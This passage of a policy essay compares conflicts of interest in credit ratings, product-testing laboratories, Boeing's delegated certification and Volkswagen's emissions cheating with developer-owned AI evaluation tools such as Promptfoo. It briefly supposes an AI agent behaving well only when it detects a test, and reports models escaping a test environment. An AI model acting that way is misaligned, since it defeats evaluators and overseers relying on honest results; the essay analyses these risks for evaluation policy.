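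Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. According to White, nobody has established why. Photocopiers were spreading, and the agencies may have feared that investors would copy a friend's manual instead of buying one. The Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 also shocked the bond market and made issuers more willing to pay for an outside opinion. The banking rules probably helped too, because an issuer without a good rating could not sell to many of the largest buyers. Makers of free testing software face the same problem the photocopier created. If people can use a test without paying, the money has to come from someone else, and the obvious candidates are the companies with the most to gain from the results.

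### S&P's ratings before and after 1974

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this period to measure the effect of issuer payment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A recession or a change in an issuer's finances should move both ratings by about the same amount. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared.

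The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. In a pre-publication summary, Jiang and colleagues (2011) estimated that this cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers were weaker and had more to gain. If S&P had become more optimistic about all bonds, the rise should have been more widespread.

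Higher ratings may also reflect better information, since an issuer can show the agency it hires forecasts and other private information. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, tested this explanation on the same change in business model. Companies that issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about tended to be more profitable later. These agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. Bonsall concluded that the higher ratings Jiang and colleagues had found were better informed. This does not easily explain why only some bonds benefited, unless the agencies did more work on bonds whose issuers paid higher fees. But it makes the 1974 switch weak evidence that issuer payment made ratings worse.

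Long relationships look more harmful. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer ties to an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or pressure the agency. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. An AI evaluator that works with the same developer for years will understand its systems better, but the developer will also learn what the evaluator looks for.

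### Moody's and its shareholders' other investments

In 1984, Security Pacific, a bank, proposed to buy Duff and Phelps, then the fourth-largest US rating agency. The Federal Reserve Board ruled that Duff and Phelps would have to stop publishing ratings if the deal went ahead, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

Moody's later had owners with a less direct interest in its ratings. Its parent company, Dun & Bradstreet, listed it separately on the stock market in 2000. From 2001 to 2010, two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 per cent of its shares and also held shares in many companies whose bonds Moody's rated. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated these companies' bonds more favourably than S&P or Fitch did.

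The working paper behind that article, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou's *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), gives figures for 9,550 new bonds from 972 companies. It counted a company as important to a Moody's shareholder if it made up at least 0.25 per cent of the shareholder's portfolio in each of the previous four quarters. Moody's rated the important companies' bonds 0.467 notches higher than S&P did, after allowing for factors such as the company's size and debts. A notch is the smallest step on the scale, such as from BBB− to BBB. The gap came from Moody's ratings, since S&P was no harder on these companies than on others.

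The advantage increased with the strength of the tie. It was 0.588 notches for companies in which Berkshire had invested and 0.45 notches for companies in which Davis, a smaller shareholder in Moody's, had invested. For the tenth of companies in which the two shareholders held the largest stakes, it was 0.73 notches. Companies owned by Moody's short-term shareholders got no significant advantage, even when those shareholders held more than 5 per cent of the agency. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's took 71 days longer to downgrade companies tied to its owners, but it did not upgrade them any faster.

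Moody's had given these issuers no special advantage before its listing, which counts against the explanation that Berkshire and Davis simply chose sound companies that deserved good ratings. Kedia and colleagues also found no evidence that the companies Moody's favoured were less likely to default, or that its rating changes moved the price of insurance against default more than usual. Both would be expected if Moody's had learned more about these companies through their shared shareholders.

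The researchers did not show that either shareholder asked Moody's for better ratings. Moody's analysts could have learned about the holdings from public filings or from the companies themselves. Former employees told the US government's inquiry into the financial crisis that going public had changed the agency's culture, with promotions and bonuses going to compliant analysts. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that Moody's became more favourable to issuers generally after 2000, relative to S&P. The published article describes the evidence of favouritism at S&P as weak. Goldman Sachs was a large, stable shareholder in S&P's parent company for only three quarters of the period.

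Half a notch is a small advantage for most bonds, saving the company about $400,000 a year in interest on an average issue of $325 million. It matters more at the border between investment grade and junk, because many institutions aren't allowed to buy junk. Moody's and S&P disagreed in 173 cases about whether a bond was investment grade. Only four of those bonds came from companies tied to Moody's owners, and Moody's gave all four the higher rating. Four bonds are too few to prove much, but the size of the overall effect is notable given how distant the tie was. The shareholders owned less than a quarter of Moody's and only part of each company it rated. OpenAI, by comparison, owns all of Promptfoo and makes the models Promptfoo tests.

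Bond buyers did not correct for the bias. They accepted the same reduction in interest for a higher Moody's rating whether or not the issuer was tied to Moody's owners, even though the shareholdings were public. Disclosing a conflict may therefore do little if each buyer has to work out how the conflict affected a particular result.

### Adjustments to the agency's model

Before 2008 the agencies also rated collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. To make one, a bank pools loans or other debts and sells claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses. If a $100 million pool has a top tranche of $70 million, the tranche's owners lose nothing until losses exceed $30 million, so it can be AAA even if the underlying loans are risky. A larger AAA tranche lets the bank sell more of the pool at a high price.

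One of the three main rating agencies used a computer model to estimate how large a CDO's AAA tranche could be, but its staff could depart from the estimate. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the model's results with the agency's final ratings for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Griffin and Tang's working paper (2009) reported that 84 per cent of the adjustments made the AAA tranche larger. On average, the adjustments enlarged it by an amount equal to 12.1 per cent of the whole CDO.

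Staff raised the AAA share most for the CDOs with the worst model results. In the bottom fifth, 42.6 per cent of the CDO could be AAA under the model, and staff raised this to 69.4 per cent. In the top fifth, the model's figure was 85.3 per cent, and staff changed almost nothing. Buyers therefore saw AAA tranches of fairly similar size on CDOs with very different model results.

The experience of a CDO's managers did not explain the adjustments, nor did protections such as insurance, and CDOs with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades later. This suggests that staff were not adjusting for something the model left out. The agency also applied a weaker default standard than its own rules required. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA. After accounting for both the adjustments and the weaker standard, the average AAA tranche had no more protection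 against losses than the agency required for BBB. Griffin and Tang's working paper put the resulting difference in value at about $86 billion for the 916 CDOs.

These figures do not show why staff made the adjustments. Staff may have wanted to keep a client, or they may have found the client's arguments more convincing than they should have, as Moore and colleagues argued about auditors. In either case, inspecting the software would not have uncovered the problem. Results from a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang wrote correlated closely with the model's results (0.82), but the model's results correlated less closely with the final ratings (0.49). Similarly, when a company publishes the code of an AI testing tool, as Promptfoo does, outsiders still cannot see what people do with the tool's output before reporting it.

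### Rating software in issuers' hands

The agencies gave the banks that built CDOs free access to their rating software. A bank could enter the details of a planned CDO and see the probable rating before asking an agency for one. Banks had strong reasons to check, since the terms of a sale often required particular ratings. The prospectus of one CDO, Independence III, made the sale conditional on the top grade from both S&P and Moody's. If the rating fell short, the bank could change the size of the tranche and try again. It could also dispute the agency's assumptions, or pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency.

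Sharing such software helps issuers plan and lets investors check an agency's arithmetic. But a bank can use it to find risks that the software misses. Suppose the software assigns every loan in a category a 5 per cent chance of default, when the true chances range from 3 to 7 per cent. The riskier loans pay more interest. A bank that fills a pool with 1,000 of the riskiest ones earns more, and the software still predicts 50 defaults when the bank should expect 70, so the AAA tranche stays the same size. The bank can do this without changing the software or entering a false number, and the software may have been accurate on average until banks began to choose loans with it in mind.

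The banks could do this without owning the software, and OpenAI could have trained its models against Promptfoo without owning it. A developer that owns the tool can also see new attacks before its competitors do, at least those that run on its own servers, and decide when to replace an old attack that its models already resist. The rating agencies kept control of their standard. They decided what counted as AAA, and a bank that disagreed had to persuade them or find another agency.

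### The case that reputation worked

White points out that issuers paid for ratings for decades before the system "blew up" over mortgage debt. During that time the agencies rated many ordinary corporate bonds, and Bonsall's results suggest that those ratings were useful. Concern for their reputation is more likely to keep agencies accurate on corporate bonds, because large companies publish accounts that professional investors can analyse, and the agencies have long experience of how such bonds perform. CDOs were newer and harder to understand. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* compares how often debt with the same Moody's rating defaulted in different markets between 1980 and 2010. It argues that if initial ratings are unbiased, upgrades and downgrades should be about equally common in the long run, and that the large differences in Moody's record are consistent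 with an upward bias driven by revenue.

AI agents seem closer to CDOs than to ordinary bonds in this respect. They are new, buyers have little experience of how they fail, and test results may be the only evidence buyers have. But reputation did not eliminate every bias even for ordinary bonds, since Moody's treated its shareholders' companies favourably in that market.

The regulations that required investors to use ratings may also have made reputation matter less to the agencies. Kedia and colleagues describe the legal scholar Partnoy's argument that the agencies prospered because their ratings let institutions comply with the rules, whether or not the ratings were accurate. An agency with poor judgement could keep its customers as long as it stayed on the approved list. White therefore wanted regulators to stop relying on ratings and let institutions get advice wherever they liked. More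 competition among approved agencies would not necessarily have helped. Kedia and colleagues also cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse as Fitch became a stronger competitor, as Strausz's model would predict if competition left the agencies with less future income to protect.

Charging investors again would not remove the conflict either. An investor who owns a bond wants a high rating, because a downgrade would reduce its price, while one betting against the bond wants a low rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might scrutinise the rating. A bank that has spent a year building an AI agent might similarly prefer an evaluator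 that lets the agent go live.

In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers. Neither payment model consistently led to stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer sudden large downgrades, but it also reversed those changes more often. The issuer-paid agencies differed enough from one another that a buyer could infer little about a rating's accuracy from who had paid for it.

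### The reforms after 2008

Congress first authorised the SEC to register and oversee rating agencies in 2006. After the financial crisis, it passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. In a speech, Kane (2020), then head of the SEC's ratings office, recalled that a Senate report on the act had blamed the agencies' errors on conflicts of interest.

One reform was meant to make it easier for competitors to expose inflated ratings. Under the SEC's Rule 17g-5, a company that hires an agency to rate structured debt, such as a CDO, must give other approved agencies access to the same information. Those agencies can then publish ratings that nobody ordered. But nobody pays for these ratings, and an agency that embarrasses an issuer may lose future work. GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5* reported that the head of the ratings office had hinted at reviewing whether the rule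 was effective. Ivey's *SEC Asked to Rescind Disclosures for Unsolicited Ratings* (2025) reported that three industry groups asked the SEC in November 2025 to drop the disclosure requirements, saying they had hurt the market for debt backed by commercial mortgages. The groups represent lenders and securities firms, which have their own reasons to want fewer disclosures.

Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical change, under which issuers of structured debt would still pay for ratings but no longer choose the agency. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study the idea. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 report considered an assignment system, changes to Rule 17g-5 and other ways of paying agencies, and recommended a roundtable discussion as the next step. The SEC never adopted the assignment system, so the US experience doesn't show whether it would have worked. Researchers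 have since proposed a similar system for AI, in which developers would pay into a common fund that chooses their evaluators.

Ratings may have improved anyway. During the crisis, investors could predict defaults much better if they also looked at where market prices disagreed with the ratings. After Dodd-Frank, those disagreements improved predictions less, which could mean that the agencies had become more careful, or just that markets were calmer. The agency that Griffin and Tang studied had changed one of its practices before Congress acted. From about April 2007, most new CDOs exactly met its stated default standard, which it had evidently been able to apply all along. Its follow-up reports on older CDOs continued to use a looser standard.

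### How far the comparison applies to AI

The evidence on payment applies most directly to outside evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers either invite outside evaluators in or commission and pay them, and control the terms in both cases. This puts developers in a position close to that of issuers. But approved rating agencies could rely on regulations that made issuers want their ratings, and few AI developers yet face a similar requirement.

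A developer that owns the tool testing its models is more closely tied to its evaluator than bond issuers were to Moody's and S&P, which rated bonds they had not issued. But customers are more likely to notice that OpenAI owns the tool testing an OpenAI model than to notice that a Moody's shareholder also owns part of a bond's issuer. Some customers will therefore trust the result less, though the Moody's case suggests that this is not a reliable safeguard.

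The bigger difference is that bond defaults are public. An AI agent that has passed a prompt-injection test may leak a customer's email without anyone noticing, and if someone does notice, the company that runs the agent may not disclose it. The model may also be replaced before a record of failures builds up, since Kalkar and colleagues report that the leading developers release a new one about every two months on average. If a bad test is harder to detect than a bad rating, concern for reputation will restrain the test's owner less than it restrains a rating agency.

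Some of the methods used to study credit ratings could still work for evaluation tools. Kedia and colleagues detected Moody's bias by comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and checking whether the gap appeared only after Moody's ownership changed. Promptfoo's ownership also changed on a known date, and old copies of the software still exist. A researcher could run a copy from before March 2026 and a current one on models from OpenAI and its competitors, and see whether the update had helped OpenAI's models more. Both copies would use the current versions of any attacks that come from Promptfoo's servers, so the comparison would not detect a bias in those attacks.

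## How product testing handles laboratories owned by manufacturers

Anyone can buy a toy or an electric drill and test it, whereas researchers have to wait years for defaults before they can check a bond rating. Governments require testing for many such products, and manufacturers often have their own good laboratories, so regulators have had to decide whether to accept those laboratories' results. US regulators have made different decisions for factory equipment, toys and aircraft.

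### Electrical equipment and "complete" independence

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), probably the best-known product-testing organisation in the US, began with insurers' money. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, its founder, the electrical engineer William Henry Merrill, inspected wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where many installations were new and posed serious risks of shock and fire. He then set up a one-room laboratory above a fire-insurance patrol station. The company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* reports that the furniture and instruments cost $350 and that two insurers' associations gave financial support.

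Fire insurers lose money when a dangerous device passes a test, so they had good reason to want faults found. They were somewhat biased toward rejecting devices, because they would pay for a fire but not for the sales a manufacturer lost when the laboratory wrongly rejected a safe device. An insurer that covered losses from leaked emails would have a similar interest in the hotel test. Today manufacturers pay UL to test their products, and a for-profit company has run UL's testing business since 2012.

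US workplace law is strict about who owns testing laboratories. Some equipment needs approval from a laboratory that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognises. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* requires these laboratories to be "completely independent" of the equipment's manufacturers and vendors, and of the employers who have to use tested equipment. Employers have a stake because a failed test could force them to replace machines they have already bought.

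OSHA has applied the rule less strictly than its wording suggests. OSHA (1995) explained that independence concerns the analysis and the decision, so a laboratory that controls both may use a manufacturer's test data. In *Curtis-Straus LLC*, OSHA preliminarily found that a laboratory was not completely independent, based on its ownership and organisation. But OSHA's policy allows some laboratories under commercial or financial pressure to keep their recognition.

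Under the 1995 interpretation, a laboratory could accept a developer's logs from the hotel test, as long as the laboratory itself decided which responses were leaks. By contrast, a bank that uses Promptfoo's default settings runs the test itself but leaves the grading to an OpenAI model.

The workplace rule also limits how laboratories can change a test. Recognised standards normally come from organisations that consult industry, users, consumers and government. A laboratory that wants to change its own test standard, including the pass mark, must notify the Labor Department, certify that the new version is at least as effective and support this with data. If officials disagree, OSHA rejects the change and publicly announces the rejection. By contrast, OpenAI can replace Promptfoo's default grader without showing anyone that the new one catches as many failures as the old.

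### In-house inspectors under ISO/IEC 17020

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that inspect products, installations and processes, divided these organisations into three types. Type A bodies were independent of everyone involved. A Type B body was an in-house inspector, a separate part of an organisation that designed, made, used or maintained the items it inspected, and it worked only for that organisation. Type C bodies had similar ties but could also work for outside customers. Building Science Institute's *Type B Verification Organization*, which adapts the Type B category for the institute's own scheme, also requires a clear separation between the inspectors' responsibilities and those of other staff.

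A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 came out on 27 March 2026, and accredited bodies have three years to switch to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. It replaces Types B and C with a single category, "non-A", a change that ISO (2026) expects to reduce ambiguity. The new edition also removes a distinction that would be useful for AI. An OpenAI team that tested only OpenAI's agents would have resembled Type B, and Promptfoo, whose users include OpenAI's competitors, is closer to Type C, but both would now be non-A.

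NATA, Australia's accreditation authority for laboratories, sets out the new conditions in its *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026). A non-A body must separate responsibility for inspection from responsibility for its other activities. The person who designs, makes or maintains an item generally may not inspect it. A Type A body may not belong to a company that makes the items it inspects "or similar competitive items", and it may not share an owner with such a company unless the owner cannot influence the result. An evaluator controlled by OpenAI therefore could not inspect an Anthropic model as a Type A body, although AEF-1 would let it call itself independent.

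These categories depend on who owns the inspector, and the standard deals with the inspector's tools separately. Bodies of every type must make sure that the technology they use, including AI, and any outside products and services are suitable. A Type A body could therefore use Promptfoo on an OpenAI model if it had checked the tool first. This seems a sensible rule for AI evaluators too, although an AI grader is hard to check. Inspectors can calibrate scales against international units of measurement, but there is no such unit for deciding what counts as a leak.

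### Firewalled laboratories for children's products

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys, and six recalls involving Mattel covered more than 2 million toys. Public alarm led Congress to pass the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. Under the act, manufacturers must have an accredited third-party laboratory test many children's products before they certify that the products meet safety rules. A laboratory that the manufacturer owns, manages or controls does not normally qualify, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can accept one if it is "firewalled", meaning it has protections against influence from its owner.

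CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) defines control broadly. A laboratory needs firewalled status to test a manufacturer's products if any of these conditions holds:

- The manufacturer owns at least 10 per cent of it, directly or through other companies.
- The manufacturer and the laboratory have the same parent company.
- The manufacturer can appoint any member of the laboratory's board or its chair, or can hire, dismiss or set the pay of its staff, even if it never does so.

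CPSC calculates an indirect stake by multiplying the percentages along the chain of ownership. If a toymaker owns 40 per cent of a holding company that owns 30 per cent of a laboratory, the toymaker's stake is 12 per cent, which is over the threshold. Voting rights don't affect this calculation, so Meta's stake in Scale AI would count as ownership.

The rule would probably not have covered the ties that biased Moody's, which ran through minority shareholders rather than a parent company. It also applies only when a laboratory tests its owner's products. A toymaker's laboratory could test a rival's toys without firewalled status, so the rule protects less well than the ISO standard against an owner who wants competitors to fail.

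To accept a firewalled laboratory, the commissioners must find that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. According to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation*, they must also find that it has procedures to protect test results from undue influence, to tell CPSC immediately if anyone tries to influence or hide a result, and to let staff report such attempts to CPSC in confidence. The laboratory also needs the same technical accreditation as an independent one.

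CPSC asks for evidence of how these procedures work. The laboratory must train its staff on them every year and keep signed attendance records. It must also submit an organisation chart naming everyone who works there and a list of any staff who report to somebody outside the laboratory. Under regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, manufacturers must also train the appropriate staff to avoid undue influence, have them sign a statement that they attended, and notify CPSC immediately of any attempt by the company to influence a result.

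Anyone may send CPSC an allegation against a laboratory. If a manufacturer has compromised the testing, CPSC can withdraw its acceptance of the laboratory, but if the laboratory is firewalled, the commissioners must order the withdrawal. In April 2024, CPSC permanently withdrew its acceptance of Bay Area Compliance Laboratories in Dongguan, China, on a ground that covers both undue influence and other interference with testing.

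A firewalled laboratory also has little control over test design, because CPSC sets the limits and specifies the methods. For example, many children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead. A laboratory that measures lead with certain X-ray methods must test at least three places, in case one spot contains less lead than the rest. During consultation on the 2013 rule, one commenter asked CPSC to drop this requirement, and it refused. An AI developer that owned the test could make a similar change itself.

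Manufacturers still have some control over testing because they choose which samples to send, although the law requires the samples to match the product in all material respects. A certificate doesn't protect them if the product turns out to be unsafe, because the product must comply with the rules even if it has passed a test.

In 2009, seven laboratories owned by Mattel became the first to get firewalled status. Claims Journal's *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party Safety Test* (2009) reported that Mattel had agreed that June to pay a $2.3 million penalty for breaking the ban on lead paint. A CPSC spokesman said the company had proved that its laboratories were insulated from corporate influence. Mattel had by then gone two years without another lead recall, but that was a short record, and the new law had changed the rules for everyone.

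The exception has stayed small. CPSC accepted four more laboratories in 2010, two of them Mattel's, which brought the total to 11. There were nearly 250 independent laboratories at the time, according to In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC recognizes ‘firewalled’ Conformity Assessment Bodies*. In *Accreditation of Seven Conformity Assessment Bodies as “Firewalled” Third Party Laboratories*, DiMatteo submitted another group of laboratories to the commissioners on behalf of CPSC's staff. The group included the testing centre of a toy factory in Foshan, China.

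By the end of May 2025, CPSC had accepted 686 laboratories of all kinds. CPSC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Extension of Approval of Information Collection* (2025) doesn't give the number of firewalled ones, and CPSC supplies the current list by email. CPSC expected three new firewalled applicants a year, compared with 40 independent and four government-owned ones, based on applications in the previous five years. Paperwork is unlikely to deter manufacturers, because CPSC estimates that preparing the material required for firewalled laboratories takes 8.4 hours. CPSC reviews its part of each laboratory's status at least every two years, when a firewalled laboratory must also update its assessment of the risk of undue influence.

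Neither the rule nor the 2025 notice compares how often firewalled and independent laboratories pass unsafe toys. The law therefore accepts firewalled laboratories because of their procedures, without proof that their results are as accurate as those of independent laboratories. CPSC could test this by buying toys that each kind of laboratory had passed and retesting them.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

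A complete test is harder to write for a new airliner than for lead in a toy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve each design, does not have enough staff to check every part itself. Under Organization Designation Authorization, some Boeing employees review analyses, witness tests and approve results on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, and the FAA supervises their unit.

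Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. A review by aviation authorities from several countries concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood how MCAS worked. The reviewers also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

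In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

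The test's design included an assumed reaction time of four seconds. Because the calculations were based on that assumption, Boeing's engineers could have checked every one correctly and still approved an unsafe system.

FAA managers did not reliably correct for Boeing's influence. The committee described cases in which they sided with Boeing against the FAA's technical experts. The managers had no financial stake in Boeing's sales, so separate ownership alone would not have prevented the failure.

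Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it and assigns them advisers at the agency. Supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. Before the FAA delegates decisions about critical systems, it must also validate the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond, the kind of assumption that failed with MCAS.

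The act also required an expert panel to review how manufacturers such as Boeing were using their delegated powers. In February 2024, the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other employees over the company's safety culture. It also found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members, particularly through their salaries and their place in the order for layoffs. This suggests that CPSC's rule for toys is right to treat the power to set a tester's pay as a form of control.

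In September 2025 the FAA resumed letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA's own inspectors issue them in alternate weeks, so the agency can compare their results. If its inspectors regularly found more faults than Boeing did, the agency would have reason to think Boeing was being lenient.

### Volkswagen's cars and the official test

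Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a test that regulators had designed. US law limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and specified how to measure them. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Manufacturers submitted results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeated some of the tests itself.

Repeating the test didn't reveal the problem, because software in the cars detected when they were being tested. The EPA said in September 2015 that the software relied on data such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

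The evidence came from road tests that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, commissioned from engineers at West Virginia University. The engineers drove three diesel cars with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was generally within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the official test in a laboratory run by California's regulator.

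The engineers published their results in 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a recall that did not fix the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

An independent laboratory running the official test would also have passed these cars. Volkswagen did not need to own the test because it knew in advance what the test involved and controlled how the cars responded. An AI agent might similarly behave well in the hotel test if it could tell that the inbox was fake, perhaps because every message dated from the same afternoon. This could happen without the developer intending it if training had rewarded the model for good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests.

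Volkswagen and Boeing both had much more reputation to lose than a small testing firm, but this did not prevent either failure. Some of the people responsible may have thought that nobody would find out, and others, such as Boeing engineers worried about their jobs, had more immediate things to lose than the company did. These cases can't show how often concern for reputation prevents cheating, though, because companies that decide not to cheat don't make the news.

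### When the outside tester fails

No breast-implant company owned TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, yet for years it approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer that was filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The manufacturer paid for the inspections, knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence before they arrived. French officials discovered the silicone when they visited the factory in 2010. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants themselves, but had to act if there were signs of a problem.

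TÜV Rheinland saw what the manufacturer chose to show it, and the same can happen to any tester, in-house or outside. Payment can also make test results less reliable. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that pollution auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported false readings.

In-house testing therefore seems safest when someone other than the owner sets the pass mark and the method, and when outsiders can obtain the product and test it in ways the manufacturer did not expect. Testing toys for lead meets both conditions. Testing Volkswagen's cars did too, but regulators relied for years on a test the company could predict, and the fraud continued until someone tested the cars on the road. With the 737 MAX, Boeing supplied a crucial assumption, and outsiders had no access to the unfinished airliner to check it. The best remaining protection was for staff to be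 able to report what they knew safely, but many were afraid to speak up.

AI agents sold to the public are more like cars than unfinished airliners, because outsiders can usually test them. But they have no equivalent of the 100 parts per million limit, so each bank sets its own limit.

Some researchers have proposed firewalls for developers' evaluation teams, but the toy rule relies on a regulator that can receive reports and exclude the laboratory. If a manager at OpenAI asked a Promptfoo engineer to make the default grader more lenient, users might notice the change in the public code but would not learn the reason for it. A toymaker would have to report such a request to CPSC immediately, but OpenAI has no equivalent duty.

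## What in-house and outside AI testing have each found

AI developers and outsiders have tested many of the same models, so their findings can be compared directly. But few of these comparisons isolate the effect of who ran the test, and they leave out much of what developers test because outsiders never see it.

### The case for in-house testing

Most outside evaluators reach a model through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends prompts and receives responses. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers also use their strongest models internally to write code, run experiments and train other models. The risk from this internal use depends on which tasks the company gives a model, which systems the model can reach and how staff monitor it, and outsiders can't see any of this by sending prompts. A developer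 could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but the real systems change constantly, and outsiders would struggle to check that the copy matched.

Outsiders can face limits even on the developer's premises. In the summer of 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

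Security is another argument for in-house testing, but it favours testing in the company's offices, whether or not the testers are employees. If outside evaluators get deep access over the internet, a thief who steals their credentials might be able to copy the model or remove its safety controls. Charnock and colleagues propose having outside evaluators work in the company's offices, where the company can supervise them and supply their computers.

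Outside testing is also harder to arrange. Visiting evaluators need vetting, legal agreements and supervised workspaces, and few organisations are qualified to do the work. When those organisations send staff to one developer, they have fewer people to test other models.

In-house testers can also start earlier. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that most scores for leading models come from the developers, and independent checks follow weeks or months after release. A developer could run the hotel test every night during training and learn by morning that a change had doubled the leak rate. If it had to hire an outside firm for each run, it would probably test much less often.

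These are good reasons for developers to test their own models, but weaker reasons for them to own tools that other people use. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo could still lead to more testing overall if customers who otherwise wouldn't have tested use the tests built into Frontier.

### Why two results can differ

Suppose OpenAI reports that the hotel agent leaks emails on 3 per cent of pages, and a university reports 7 per cent. There are three possible explanations:

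- **Bias:** OpenAI's staff made choices that favoured their own agent.
- **Different conditions:** the university tested another version of the model, or gave it different tools or less time.
- **Different questions:** the university counted drafted emails as leaks and OpenAI did not.

The explanations can overlap, because a developer may choose the conditions or the question based on the score they will produce. To isolate bias, the two testers would need to use the same model, tasks, settings and definition of failure. Any remaining differences in their results would probably be errors if they went in both directions, but bias would be more likely if they mostly favoured the developer.

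### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-known case of a developer owning a test that an outside organisation ran. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 as a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a researcher several hours. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

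The public did not know about OpenAI's involvement at first, because Epoch's contract required the company's permission to disclose it. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December. Epoch then named OpenAI as a partner without explaining who owned the problems or who could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

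In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25 per cent of the problems. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch had put earlier models, such as GPT-4, below 2 per cent. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

OpenAI owned the test and had most of the answers, so bias was an obvious suspicion, but the testing conditions had also changed. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may also have allowed more computing per problem or used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

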